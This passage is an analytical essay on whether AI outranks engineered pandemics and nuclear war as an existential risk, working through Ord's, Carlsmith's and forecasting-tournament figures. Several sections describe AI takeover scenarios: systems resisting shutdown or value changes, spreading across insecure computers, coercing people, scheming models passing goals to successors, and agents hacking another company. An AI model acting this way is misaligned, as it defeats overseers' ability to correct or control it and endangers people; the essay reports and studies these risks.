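Better defences could widen the gap again. In his 2024 talk, Ord was most excited about technologies that don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance. One is metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample. Laboratories could use it on waste water to spot an unfamiliar sequence that was becoming more common, perhaps before anyone had symptoms. Other technologies clean the air. Ord was surprised by how rarely Covid spread on planes, which he attributes largely to their ventilation and filters. He thinks offices and schools could have similar systems or use ultraviolet light that kills germs.

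These defences may work better than medicine against a deliberate attack. An attacker might plan for a particular vaccine, but a filter or mask can block airborne germs that nobody has identified. These defences also need little cooperation from the public, and Ord says that research on them does not help attackers.

Protective equipment could also be cheap. Snyder-Beattie told Robert Wiblin in an interview that if it cost $10 per person and lasted 20 years in storage, it would cost about 50 cents per person a year. Stockpiling it for everyone in the United States would then cost less than 2% of the roughly $10 billion a year that he says the country spends on missile defence.

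Vaccines would still matter, because people can't stay behind masks and filters forever. Experts had expected a Covid vaccine to take at least two years, but several were ready within one. That speed would halve the time the other defences have to last, though even a year would be very long in a pandemic that killed most of the people it infected.

Ord's 1 in 30 already assumes that people will respond to the danger, so these defences should lower it only if they turn out better than he expected in 2020. Vaccines have, but government spending on pandemic preparedness has not, and most of the other technologies will protect few people until someone pays to install them. If the defences eventually halved the risk from engineered pandemics, the risk from AI would be six times as large instead of three.

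## How far the permanence of an AI catastrophe would have to fall

AI could also lose first place if an AI catastrophe turned out to be less permanent than Ord assumes. Suppose that losing control to AI always destroyed humanity's potential, so that the permanence factor, *s*, started at 100%. Ord's figures then give these break-even values:

| AI compared with | Existential risk from that hazard | Risk ratio | Break-even *s* |
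|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 3 | 33% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 100 | 1% |
| Nuclear war, if nobody ever recovered from it | 5% | 2 | 50% |

For AI and engineered pandemics to be equal existential risks, two out of three losses of control over AI would have to end well, either because people regained control or because the world that followed was good. For AI and nuclear war to be equal risks, 99 out of 100 would have to end well. Even if every full-scale nuclear war ended humanity's future, half of all losses of control would have to end well for the two risks to be equal.

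If someone is also more pessimistic than Ord about pandemics, *s* doesn't have to fall as far. If *q* for pandemics rises by half, their existential risk rises from 3.3% to 5%, and if *s* halves, AI's risk falls from 10% to 5%. In the earlier example of a pandemic that kills more than a tenth of humanity, *q* would only have to rise from 17% to 25%.

### What Ord's 20% contains

Ord does not appear to have published a value for *s*. He gave only a 50% chance of AI more intelligent than humanity and a 20% chance of then losing control of the future, "in a negative way", as he told Wiblin and colleagues. The 50% had some outside support in 2020, since surveys of AI experts and of the public both gave about the same figure. For the 20%, he relied mainly on the views of people trying to align AI with human values, who were finding the work extremely difficult and were not very hopeful.

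He is not confident in the 20%, and said that a reasonable starting estimate of the chance of humans no longer being in charge could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. If the 50% stays fixed, that range puts the existential risk from AI between 2.5% and 47.5%. The lowest value is below his figure for engineered pandemics. The risk from AI would equal the risk from engineered pandemics if the 20% fell to 6.7%, and the risk from nuclear war if it fell to 0.2%.

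Because the 20% also includes never regaining control, many values of *s* are compatible with it:

| Chance of losing control, if the AI exists | Chance of losing control this century | *s* | Break-even *s* for pandemics | Break-even *s* for nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 100% | 33% | 1% |
| 40% | 20% | 50% | 17% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 40% | 25% | 8% | 0.25% |
| 100% | 50% | 20% | 7% | 0.2% |

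*s* can't start below 20%, because at 20% people are already certain to lose control once the AI exists. Someone who thinks nine out of ten losses of control would end well can't accept Ord's 10%, because with a 50% chance of creating the AI, the existential risk could be at most 5%.

### Carlsmith's 95%

As a researcher at Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the danger into six steps. He estimated the chance of each by 2070, assuming that all the earlier ones had happened:

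- People can build AI systems that make plans, understand how to gain power, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or military strategy: 65%.
- There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
- It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
- Some systems in use do seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
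- This grows until AI has permanently disempowered almost all of humanity: 40%.
- The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

If *s* starts at 95%, the break-even value for pandemics is a third of that, or about 32%, and the value for nuclear war is just under 1%. These are almost the same as before. But the 95% is only the chance that an already permanent loss of control ruins the future, so it can't also be the chance that people fail to regain control. Carlsmith says he hasn't thought about this step very much.

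Carlsmith's estimate of permanence is part of the 40% in the previous step. If the event is instead the trillion dollars of damage, *s* is 40% × 95%, or 38%. With Ord's ratio of 3, *s* would have to fall to about 13% for AI to match pandemics. Carlsmith doesn't separately estimate how often people would regain control after losing it completely, which is the figure a sceptic about permanence most needs.

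### Taking control back

Carlsmith thinks AI systems that seek power could fail. They would need money, computing power and often physical infrastructure, and a single chip factory costs billions of dollars. They would also face people with better defences than today's, perhaps including AI that people still controlled, and the systems seeking power might have to compete with each other. He finds it plausible that people would contain a series of increasingly serious AI failures. A frightening enough failure could lead countries to agree on bans that would have seemed impossible before.

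He also doubts that warnings are always enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and climate change was still getting worse when he wrote. A company that knew its AI was dangerous might keep using it because its competitors were doing the same.

Most of this affects *p*(AI), the chance of losing control, rather than *s*, because people who contain a dangerous system have not lost control of the world. It affects *s* only if the event starts at an earlier point, such as the trillion dollars of damage.

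Recovery from a complete loss of control is harder to imagine. Carlsmith considers an AI with so many backup copies that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. Doing so would itself be an enormous disaster, but their descendants could still rebuild. He also considers a compromise in which people share power with an AI they can't remove. This might save part of humanity's potential, but he questions whether it would last, because the AI would have reasons to keep increasing its power.

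Ord told Wiblin in July 2026 that a superintelligent AI might at first be like a brilliant graduate who lacks practical experience, relationships and other people's trust. Depending on the job, it might need six months to 20 years to match senior people. He was discussing the economy, but an AI that had seized power might have the same gaps. If it needed human help to keep factories and power stations running, people would have some leverage during those years, which could support the optimists' case.

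In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), the economists Growiec and Prettner expect no such reversal. They argue that an AI with almost any goal will resist being switched off or having its goal changed, because either would make it achieve less of that goal. They point to a 2024 experiment in which researchers observed Anthropic's model Claude resisting a change to its values.

They expect a takeover to be irreversible mainly because AI would grow stronger much faster than people could. Computing power has historically grown by 20–30% a year. At 25% a year, an AI would have about nine times as much after a decade and 87 times as much after two, while human brains would stay the same.

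People would also struggle to find refuge because an AI, unlike a nuclear war or a natural disease, could look for those who had escaped. Carlsmith similarly contrasts AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to stop anyone from cleaning it up. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that an AI might spread to millions of insecure computers and pay, threaten or entice people to act for it. Once it had the power of a nation state, it would be "almost impossible to eradicate".

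Competition between several AIs might not help either. Carlsmith compares people in that situation to chimpanzees, who have no more power over their future just because no single human rules the world.

The disagreement about permanence depends largely on whether people's chances of taking back control would shrink over time. If they had a constant 1% chance each year, they would have a two-thirds chance of succeeding within about 110 years, which would bring *s* down to 33%. Ord's definition would count even a much slower recovery, as long as people regained their potential. But if the yearly chance started at 1% and shrank by a tenth each year as the AI grew stronger, they would have only about a 10% chance of ever succeeding. To raise that to two-thirds, the chance in the first year would have to be about 11%.

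Nobody can take control back if the AI has killed everyone. Ord does not claim that an AI would do this, since humans might be the most interesting thing it had access to. But unless a world without humans could be a good one, *s* can't be lower than the share of losses of control that end in human extinction. So to believe that *s* is as low as 1%, where AI would match nuclear war, a reader would have to be at least 99% confident that an AI that took control would not kill everyone.

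### If the AI system fails

People might also regain control because the AI stopped working, which Growiec and Prettner treat as another way for a takeover to end badly. They suggest that an AI might "wirehead" (stimulate its own reward signal instead of pursuing its task) or stop functioning for some other reason. If AI had been running the whole economy, its failure could leave people without food, power or the skills to restore them.

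But those people would be in much the same position as the survivors of a global collapse. If enough of them were alive and could still farm, the evidence on rebuilding suggests their descendants would have a good chance of recovering. Counting every breakdown as permanent is therefore probably too pessimistic. How much this lowers *s* depends on how often such an AI would fail before it had killed everyone or made the Earth much harder to live on, and nobody has good evidence about that.

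The same optimism about rebuilding applies to pandemics and nuclear war. If it halves *q* for pandemics, their existential risk falls to 1.7%, and the break-even *s* falls from 33% to 17%.

### A successor world with value

A permanent loss of control might not be an existential catastrophe if the world that followed was good enough. Carlsmith points out that Ord's book counts any new kinds of moral agents that people create as part of "humanity". Under Ord's definition, a civilization of flourishing AI minds could therefore fulfil humanity's potential even if humans no longer ran it.

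Carlsmith gives several reasons someone might expect this. All highly intelligent minds might come to share the same values, the AI might be conscious and happy, or its goals might at least partly match ours. He is sceptical that intelligence leads to good values. If programmers built an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent would not persuade it that it ought to win. He also thinks it unwise to count on an AI finding it useful to cooperate with people much weaker than itself.

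Other researchers are more hopeful. Nine reviewers of Carlsmith's report put the chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe between 50% and 98%, while a tenth, who may have misread the question, put it near zero. The reviewer who gave 50% thought the AI's values would probably be only slightly wrong, and might be better than ours. A panel of superforecasters later gave 40%. If the superforecasters are right, people would need only about a one in six chance of taking control back for *s* to fall to 33%.

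Growiec and Prettner also separate permanence from harm. They expect an AI takeover to be irreversible, but if the AI wants people to flourish and can correct its understanding of what that means, the result is what they call "cornucopia". If *a* is the chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and *b* is the chance that good goals later go wrong because it can't correct them, then:

chance that a takeover ends in doom = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *b*

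If *a* and *b* are both 50%, the result is 75%. If both are 10%, it is 19%, below the break-even value for pandemics in Ord's figures. But Growiec and Prettner combine these lower numbers with an 80% chance of a takeover, so the total risk is still about 15%. They offer these numbers as illustrations rather than estimates.

Ord's 10% may already exclude good takeovers, because he described losing control "in a negative way". Lowering *s* to allow for them could therefore make the same correction twice.

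Some people want AI to succeed humanity. Daniel Faggella, who interviewed Ord in The Trajectory's *Crucial Updates on the Evolving AGI Risk Landscape* (2025), hosts a podcast about how people should create a "worthy successor". Carlsmith accepts that sharing power with AI may ultimately be right, but he wants people to choose it knowingly. An AI that seized power would not have passed any test of worthiness, so the case for creating a good successor is only weak evidence that an accidental one would be good.

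### What faster AI progress changes

The 50% in Ord's estimate now looks too low. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes mounting evidence that AI progress has accelerated. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", but two months later he called them "alien tools". AI has also disproved Erdős's famous unit-distance conjecture. Ord was impressed that it did so by connecting two areas of mathematics that mathematicians had not known were related.

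Ord's own forecast for transformative AI has moved well above 50%. The 80% range he gave in July ends more than a century away, with roughly a 10% chance of later dates, so he seems to put the chance within a hundred years at a little under 90%. Transformative AI is close to the milestone he meant in 2020, but not identical.

If the 20% stays the same, a higher chance of creating such an AI raises the risk and makes the thresholds harder to reach:

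| Chance of creating the AI | Existential risk from AI | Ratio to pandemics | Ratio to nuclear war | Break-even *s* for pandemics | Break-even *s* for nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 3 | 100 | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 18% | 5.4 | 180 | 19% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 20% | 6 | 200 | 17% | 0.5% |

The break-even values assume that *s* starts at 100%. If AI is certain to arrive, a threefold error in one of Ord's estimates would no longer be enough to make the risks from pandemics and AI equal. Five out of six losses of control would have to end well, instead of two out of three.

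There are still reasons to doubt that such an AI will arrive soon. Wiblin reports that models struggle with complex real-world work, which researchers have tested by having AIs manage a real café and a shop. Ord points out that training works best when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. An AI that had to learn to run a café this way might first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. But even if researchers took twenty or thirty years to overcome such an obstacle, the chance of such an AI arriving within a century would hardly change.

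Progress in AI is much weaker evidence about the 20%. When a model writes software or solves an open problem, we learn about its abilities but not how it would act if it could take over. It also isn't enough for models to know a lot about ethics. Ord said in 2024 that the remaining challenge was "making them care".

Faster progress could make that challenge harder. Ord told Wiblin that if AI takes over more of the research that improves AI, its abilities might grow faster than people's understanding of how to control it. If five years of progress happened in one year, people might not see the smaller failures that would have taught them to be careful. A scheming model that helped design its successor could also pass on its goals. Replacing the model would then not remove the problem, so *s* would rise as well as *p*(AI).

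But Ord expects this kind of self-improvement to be gradual, with people still involved and able to correct mistakes. He thinks more capable systems will make the danger easier to see, which could help the United States and China agree not to build superintelligence. Such an agreement might lower both the chance that someone builds it and the chance of losing control if they do.

We can learn little from the early failures about whether an AI catastrophe would be permanent. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is evidence that agents can cause trouble outside their developer's systems. But people had not lost control of the world, so their response can't show whether they could regain control from an AI that had taken it.

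If AI more intelligent than humanity is certain to arrive this century, the 20% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe would have to fall to 10% just to match Ord's original estimate of the risk from AI. It would have to fall to 3.3% for AI to tie with engineered pandemics, and to 0.1% to tie with nuclear war.

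## Forecasts in which the ranking depends on severity

Ord gave a single probability for each hazard, but other forecasters have given two, one for mass death and one for extinction. Dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of mass death gives a rough value for *q* or *s*, which a reader can use to calculate the break-even value without relying on Ord's estimates.

### Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

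The most detailed numbers come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biosecurity. Over four stages, they made forecasts alone and then worked in teams, where they shared their reasons and tried to persuade each other. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the Institute rewarded participants for correctly predicting each other's answers.

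A catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians for the superforecasters, from which the last two columns follow:

| Hazard | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction, if there is a catastrophe | Break-even value for matching AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
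| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% | – |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 48% |

The superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill nearly everyone.

With Ord's figures, no value of *q* could make nuclear war as great a risk as AI. The superforecasters put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, more than ten times their 0.38% for extinction through AI, so *q* for nuclear war would only have to rise about fivefold, from 1.9% to 9.5%, to make the two risks equal. They would also be equal if *q* for AI fell from 18% to about 3.5%.

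Ord's ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk is 100 and the superforecasters' is 5, although the Institute writes that they agree on it. They almost agree about the risk from nuclear war, which he puts at 0.1%, but his figure for AI is 26 times theirs.

Engineered pathogens would need a much bigger change than nuclear war to match AI. Their *q* would have to rise 38-fold, to 48%, or AI's would have to fall from 18% to about 0.5%. Superforecasters therefore rank pandemics far below nuclear war, whereas Ord ranks them above it.

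The forecasters' written arguments suggest why they expected a nuclear catastrophe to leave more survivors. A war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and nobody would have a reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or a remote Pacific island. Some forecasters similarly argued that an AI would gain little by hunting down millions of people in remote places. Remoteness would be less protection if an AI killed people to stop them from shutting it down or used up resources they need to survive, as others replied it might.

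The evidence on nuclear winter makes it hard to believe that one in ten nuclear catastrophes would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The tournament's extinction question, however, left out collapses that people survive but never recover from. Including them, with the earlier example's 30% chance of worldwide collapse and 5% chance of never rebuilding, raises *q* to about 3.3%, which still makes nuclear war only about a third as great a risk as AI. For *q* to reach 9.5%, the chance of never rebuilding would have to be 26%.

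### Experts put AI first at both levels

The experts' medians give a different picture. Each row below comes from specialists in that hazard:

| Hazard | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction, if there is a catastrophe | Break-even value for matching AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 3% | 25% | – |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% | 38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 1% | 33% | 100% |

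AI now ranks first for both mass death and extinction, and only second place depends on severity. Nuclear weapons are more likely than engineered pathogens to cause a catastrophe but less likely to cause extinction.

In the experts' forecasts, AI is three times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, the same ratio as in Ord's table. Pathogens would need a *q* of 100% to match AI, because the experts' 3% chance of a catastrophe equals their 3% chance of extinction through AI. If some survivors of such a pandemic would recover, *q* would be below 100%, and the two risks could be equal only if one of the other numbers were different too.

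The 1% for pathogens is also the least reliable number in the table. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that the organizers worried that discussing extinction by disease might give someone dangerous ideas, so they asked about it only in surveys before and after the tournament. Only seven biosecurity experts answered the second survey, and they had not been able to debate the question. The same post ranks biological risks below nuclear war for every group of participants, which doesn't fit the experts' 1% for pathogens and 0.55% for nuclear war.

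Nuclear experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 8% and superforecasters put it at 4%, but the experts' figure for extinction was more than seven times the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Some forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would cause one. This is mainly a disagreement about *q*, and it changes the break-even value less than one might expect, because *q* would have to rise about fivefold on either group's figures.

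### The same reversal in 2008

The 2008 Oxford survey behind Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 2% for engineered pandemics has a similar pattern. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published its medians for disasters before 2100:

| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction, if a billion die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
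| The biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |

Engineered pandemics and nuclear war were each forecast to be twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people, but AI was forecast to be the most likely of the three to kill everyone. Pandemics or nuclear war would match AI's extinction risk if half of the disasters in which they killed a billion people ended in extinction. The forecasts imply that all AI disasters that killed a billion people would end in extinction. If only 40% did, AI's extinction risk would equal that of pandemics, and if only 20% did, it would equal that of nuclear war.

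Setting the threshold for the event at a million deaths lowers the break-even value for both hazards to about 17%, but most wars and pandemics of that size do not come close to killing everyone.

The ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk is 5 in this survey, 5.1 for the tournament's superforecasters and 5.5 for its experts, all far below Ord's 100. The first three ratios are strikingly close, but the three groups could share a mistake. Sandberg and Bostrom warn readers to treat their results with caution. For example, they excluded blank answers, some of which may have come from people who thought the chance was zero.

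### Why these are not real conditional estimates

The 100% for AI in 2008 comes from dividing one median by another, and the participant who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other. So the figure probably doesn't mean that the participants were certain an AI that killed a billion people would kill everyone.

Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 4% and 10%, and the chance of extinction at 0.9%, 0.04% and 0.1%, respectively. Dividing the median chance of extinction (0.1%) by the median chance of a catastrophe (4%) gives a 2.5% chance of extinction after a catastrophe, but the forecasters' own figures are 90%, 1% and 1%.

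The superforecasters' medians for nuclear weapons imply that a catastrophe has a 0.2% chance of causing extinction in the period to 2030, but a 1.9% chance in the period to 2100, nine times as high. Larger arsenals might make a later war deadlier, but a ninefold increase seems like a lot. The superforecasters may have found it hard to give consistent answers about such unlikely events, since they put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2030 at 1 in 100,000.

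The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of such small probabilities. In a discussion of the Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a commenter pointed out that members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the Institute replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible, but even a tenfold effect on one question and not the other would exceed the fivefold gap between AI and nuclear war.

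The choice of forecasters also matters. According to the same discussion, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

The fifth of superforecasters who best predicted everyone's answers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1.82%, close to the median for all superforecasters, but the chance of extinction from AI at only 0.088%. With these estimates, an AI catastrophe would have a 4.8% chance of causing extinction, compared with 18% for all superforecasters. If this group's estimate for nuclear weapons were the same as the other superforecasters', AI would be only 1.2 times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.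 Their nuclear estimate was probably lower, though, because people who predicted others' answers well tended to give lower estimates for every hazard.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that months of debate between specialists and superforecasters did little to change either side's views, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments.

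### Catastrophes that leave people alive

The tournament's biggest omission for AI may be a takeover that most people survive. If an AI took permanent control and killed less than a tenth of humanity, the outcome would be neither a catastrophe nor an extinction under the tournament's definitions, but it could fall under Ord's.

Including such takeovers raises the break-even value of *q* for nuclear war. If their probability were 1%, AI's existential risk on the superforecasters' numbers would rise from 0.38% to 1.38%, and the break-even value would rise from 9.5% to about 35%. On the experts' numbers, a 5% chance of such a takeover would raise AI's risk to 8%, and nuclear war could match it only if every nuclear catastrophe ended humanity's future. The 1% and 5% figures are illustrative assumptions.

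In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up with a wider definition. It brought together 11 sceptics of AI risk, mainly superforecasters, and 11 AI experts who were concerned about it to estimate the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either extinction or unrecoverable collapse. Josh Rosenberg, who co-wrote the study, defined such a collapse in a reply that appears in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*. The world's annual output would have to stay below $1 trillion, about a hundredth of its present level, or its population below a million, in either case for at least a million years.

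The concerned group's median for AI risk was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, a 167-fold difference. The tournament's nuclear experts gave an 8% chance of a nuclear catastrophe, so even a *q* of 100% would leave nuclear risk below the concerned group's 20%. With the sceptics' 0.12% and the superforecasters' 4% for a nuclear catastrophe, the break-even *q* would be 3%, less than twice the 1.9% that follows from the superforecasters' medians. This comparison mixes different groups, and the organizers chose the concerned and sceptical participants because they disagreed about AI.

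Even the wider definition leaves out a future in which billions of people live permanently under an AI's control in an economy larger than today's.

### What has happened to the 2022 forecasts

The AI forecasts are now old, and many of the short-term ones were too low. The Institute reviewed the tournament in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, when 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes on three tests of AI ability and a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while AI experts had given them 24.6%. Superforecasters had given the gold medal, which AI achieved in July 2025, a probability of 2.3%.

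This mistake continued in later forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most.

The superforecasters' estimates of AI risk depended heavily on whether advanced AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, they put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 1% if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, existed by 2070. The same people had said 0.225% without that assumption. AI experts' estimates rose from 2% to 6% when they assumed AGI by 2070. If the chance of a nuclear catastrophe stayed at 4%, the superforecasters' 1% would raise the break-even *q* for nuclear war from 9.5% to 25%. With the experts' estimates of 8% for a nuclear catastrophe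 and 6% for extinction through AI, it would be 75%.

Faster progress doesn't prove that the people who worried most were right about the danger. Across all 38 questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

### Newer forecasts

Expectations of AGI have risen since the tournament. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster on the Institute's regular AI panel both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel's definition of AGI differs somewhat from the tournament's and covers only non-physical work.

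The panel forecast catastrophic risk again in May and June 2026, using the same threshold of 10% of humanity dying within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes two scenarios for AI progress by 2030: a slow one, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

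| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk | About 30% | 67% |

If AI progress is rapid, AI is the main danger even for mass death, so the ranking no longer changes with severity as it did in the superforecasters' 2022 forecasts. If progress is slow, the other hazards together are more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity.

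In this survey the Institute also calculated each expert's ratio before taking the median, which avoids the problem with dividing medians. The median ratio for rapid progress was 67%. Dividing the median for AI (10%) by the median for all causes (15%) gives the same result, so dividing medians can work well.

The survey did not cover extinction, so it gives no new value for *s*. If the 25% from the 2022 experts still applied, a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe would mean a 2.5% chance of extinction from AI. The other hazards together would have about a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, so half of those catastrophes would have to end in extinction to match the risk from AI.

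The Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the newer experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, without assuming a particular scenario. The tournament's AI experts had said 5%. The two groups consist of different people, so the lower figure doesn't show that anyone became less worried.

Forecast probabilities are much higher when less severe harm counts. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, but almost none of these smaller events would threaten humanity's survival.

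### Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has asked about both levels of severity for several years. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2021), a forum post with later updates, includes figures dated June 2022. Forecasters gave AI a 3.06% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 1.56% chance of causing near-extinction. The figures for nuclear war were 1.87% and 0.06%, and for biotechnology 2.21% and 0.07%.

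AI leads at both levels of severity here. About half of AI catastrophes would end in near-extinction, compared with 3.2% for each of the other two hazards. To match AI, that share would have to rise to 83% for nuclear war or 71% for biotechnology.

"Near-extinction" on Metaculus means a population loss of at least 95%, which could leave up to 400 million people alive. Survivors would probably have a better chance of rebuilding after a war or pandemic than with a hostile AI still in control, so using this threshold for all three risks probably understates AI's lead as an existential risk.

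Metaculus also asked directly how likely a nuclear catastrophe would be to kill that many people. In late 2024, the forecast was 5%, fairly close to the 3.2% from dividing the earlier figures. Forecasters at that time gave a 30% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the *Ragnarök Question Series* put the chance that nuclear war would be the cause at 26%. Multiplying the 30%, 26% and 5% gives a 0.39% chance of near-extinction through nuclear war, more than six times the 2022 figure. If AI's 1.56% had not changed, its lead would have shrunk from 26-fold to fourfold. But AI's probability may well have risen too, since the 2022 figures for all hazards added up to only about 10%, a third of the later total.

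## How uncertainty and links between hazards affect the ranking

A break-even value shows how wrong an estimate would have to be for the order to change, but not how likely that error is. Estimating the chance of a reversal also requires assuming how large the errors are. As a starting point, Ord says that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. The calculations below illustrate what errors of a given size would imply, but they are not findings about the real risks, because nobody has a better-informed estimate to check Ord's against.

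### From a factor of three to a chance of reversal

The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that when people multiply several uncertain numbers, the result tends to follow a lognormal distribution. This is a bell curve on a scale where each step is a factor of ten. Suppose that Ord's figures are medians, that the errors in them are independent, and that a factor of three is one standard deviation, which gives each figure a 68% chance of being within a factor of three of the truth. The chance that pandemics are really the greater risk then follows in four steps:

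1. A factor of three is log₁₀ 3, or 0.477 steps.
2. The gap between AI and pandemics contains the errors of both estimates, so its standard deviation is √(0.477² + 0.477²), or 0.675 steps.
3. AI leads pandemics by a factor of three, which is 0.477 ÷ 0.675, or 0.71 standard deviations.
4. About 24% of a bell curve is more than 0.71 standard deviations below the middle.

Pandemics therefore have a 24% chance of being a greater risk than AI. AI's lead over nuclear war is two steps, or 2.96 standard deviations, so nuclear war has a 0.15% chance of being a greater risk than AI.

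"Could easily be" is vague, though, and Ord might have meant that 90% of his errors would be smaller than a factor of three. The standard deviation of each estimate would then be 0.29 steps, roughly a factor of two. The chance of a reversal would fall to 12% for pandemics and to about 1 in 2 million for nuclear war. The nuclear figure is surely too low, because Ord is more likely than that to have misunderstood something basic about nuclear war.

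The errors may not be independent either. If Ord is too gloomy about how people handle new technology, his figures for AI and pandemics are probably both too high, and AI still ranks higher. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the gap between the two estimates is 0.477 × √(2 × (1 − 0.5)), or 0.477 steps. AI's lead is then exactly one standard deviation, and the chance that pandemics are ahead falls from 24% to 16%.

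Errors could also go in opposite directions. Someone might be fairly sure that the total risk is about 1 in 6 but unsure how to divide it, so assigning too much to AI would leave too little for other hazards. With a correlation of −0.5 between the errors, the chance that pandemics pose a greater risk than AI rises to 28%. A positive correlation seems more likely, because faster AI progress than Ord expected would raise the risk from AI and could also help people make pathogens.

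### Larger errors

Forecasters disagree by much more than a factor of three. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, draw attention to the spread of answers in the 2022 tournament. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction through AI ran from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range. On a bell curve, that implies a standard deviation of about 1.25 steps, or a factor of 18. If Ord's errors are as large as the differences between those experts, his figures say much less about the order:

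| One standard deviation | Chance that pandemics exceed AI | Chance that nuclear war exceeds AI |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 2 | 12% | Less than 0.0001% |
| A factor of 3 | 24% | 0.15% |
| A factor of 18 | 39% | 13% |
| A factor of 100 | 43% | 24% |

All the rows assume independent errors. As the errors grow, both chances approach 50%, where the estimates carry no information about the order. In the last row, nuclear war has the same 24% chance that pandemics had with smaller errors, because AI's lead again equals one standard deviation.

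With errors as large as those in the last row, AI's risk has a 31% chance of coming out above 100%, which is impossible. Capping every risk at 100% lowers the chances of a reversal to about 40% for pandemics and 23% for nuclear war, and produces ties in another 7% and 2% of cases, respectively.

Disagreement is only a rough guide to error. Ord studied the subject for years, so his estimate may be better than a typical panellist's, but a whole group can also share a mistake, which wouldn't show up as disagreement. Even a 43% chance of a reversal is no reason to rank pandemics first, since AI would still be more likely to be the greater risk.

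### Is the top risk on a list usually too high?

The analysis so far has treated errors as equally likely to raise or lower an estimate. For the hazard ranked first, an overestimate may be more likely. Suppose hazard A has a true risk of 0.25% and hazard B a true risk of 1%. If an analyst estimates B at 1.1% but A at 2%, eight times too high, A ranks first because of the error. When people rank uncertain estimates, the highest tends to be an overestimate, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Similarly, the winning bidder in an auction is often the one who overvalued the prize most.

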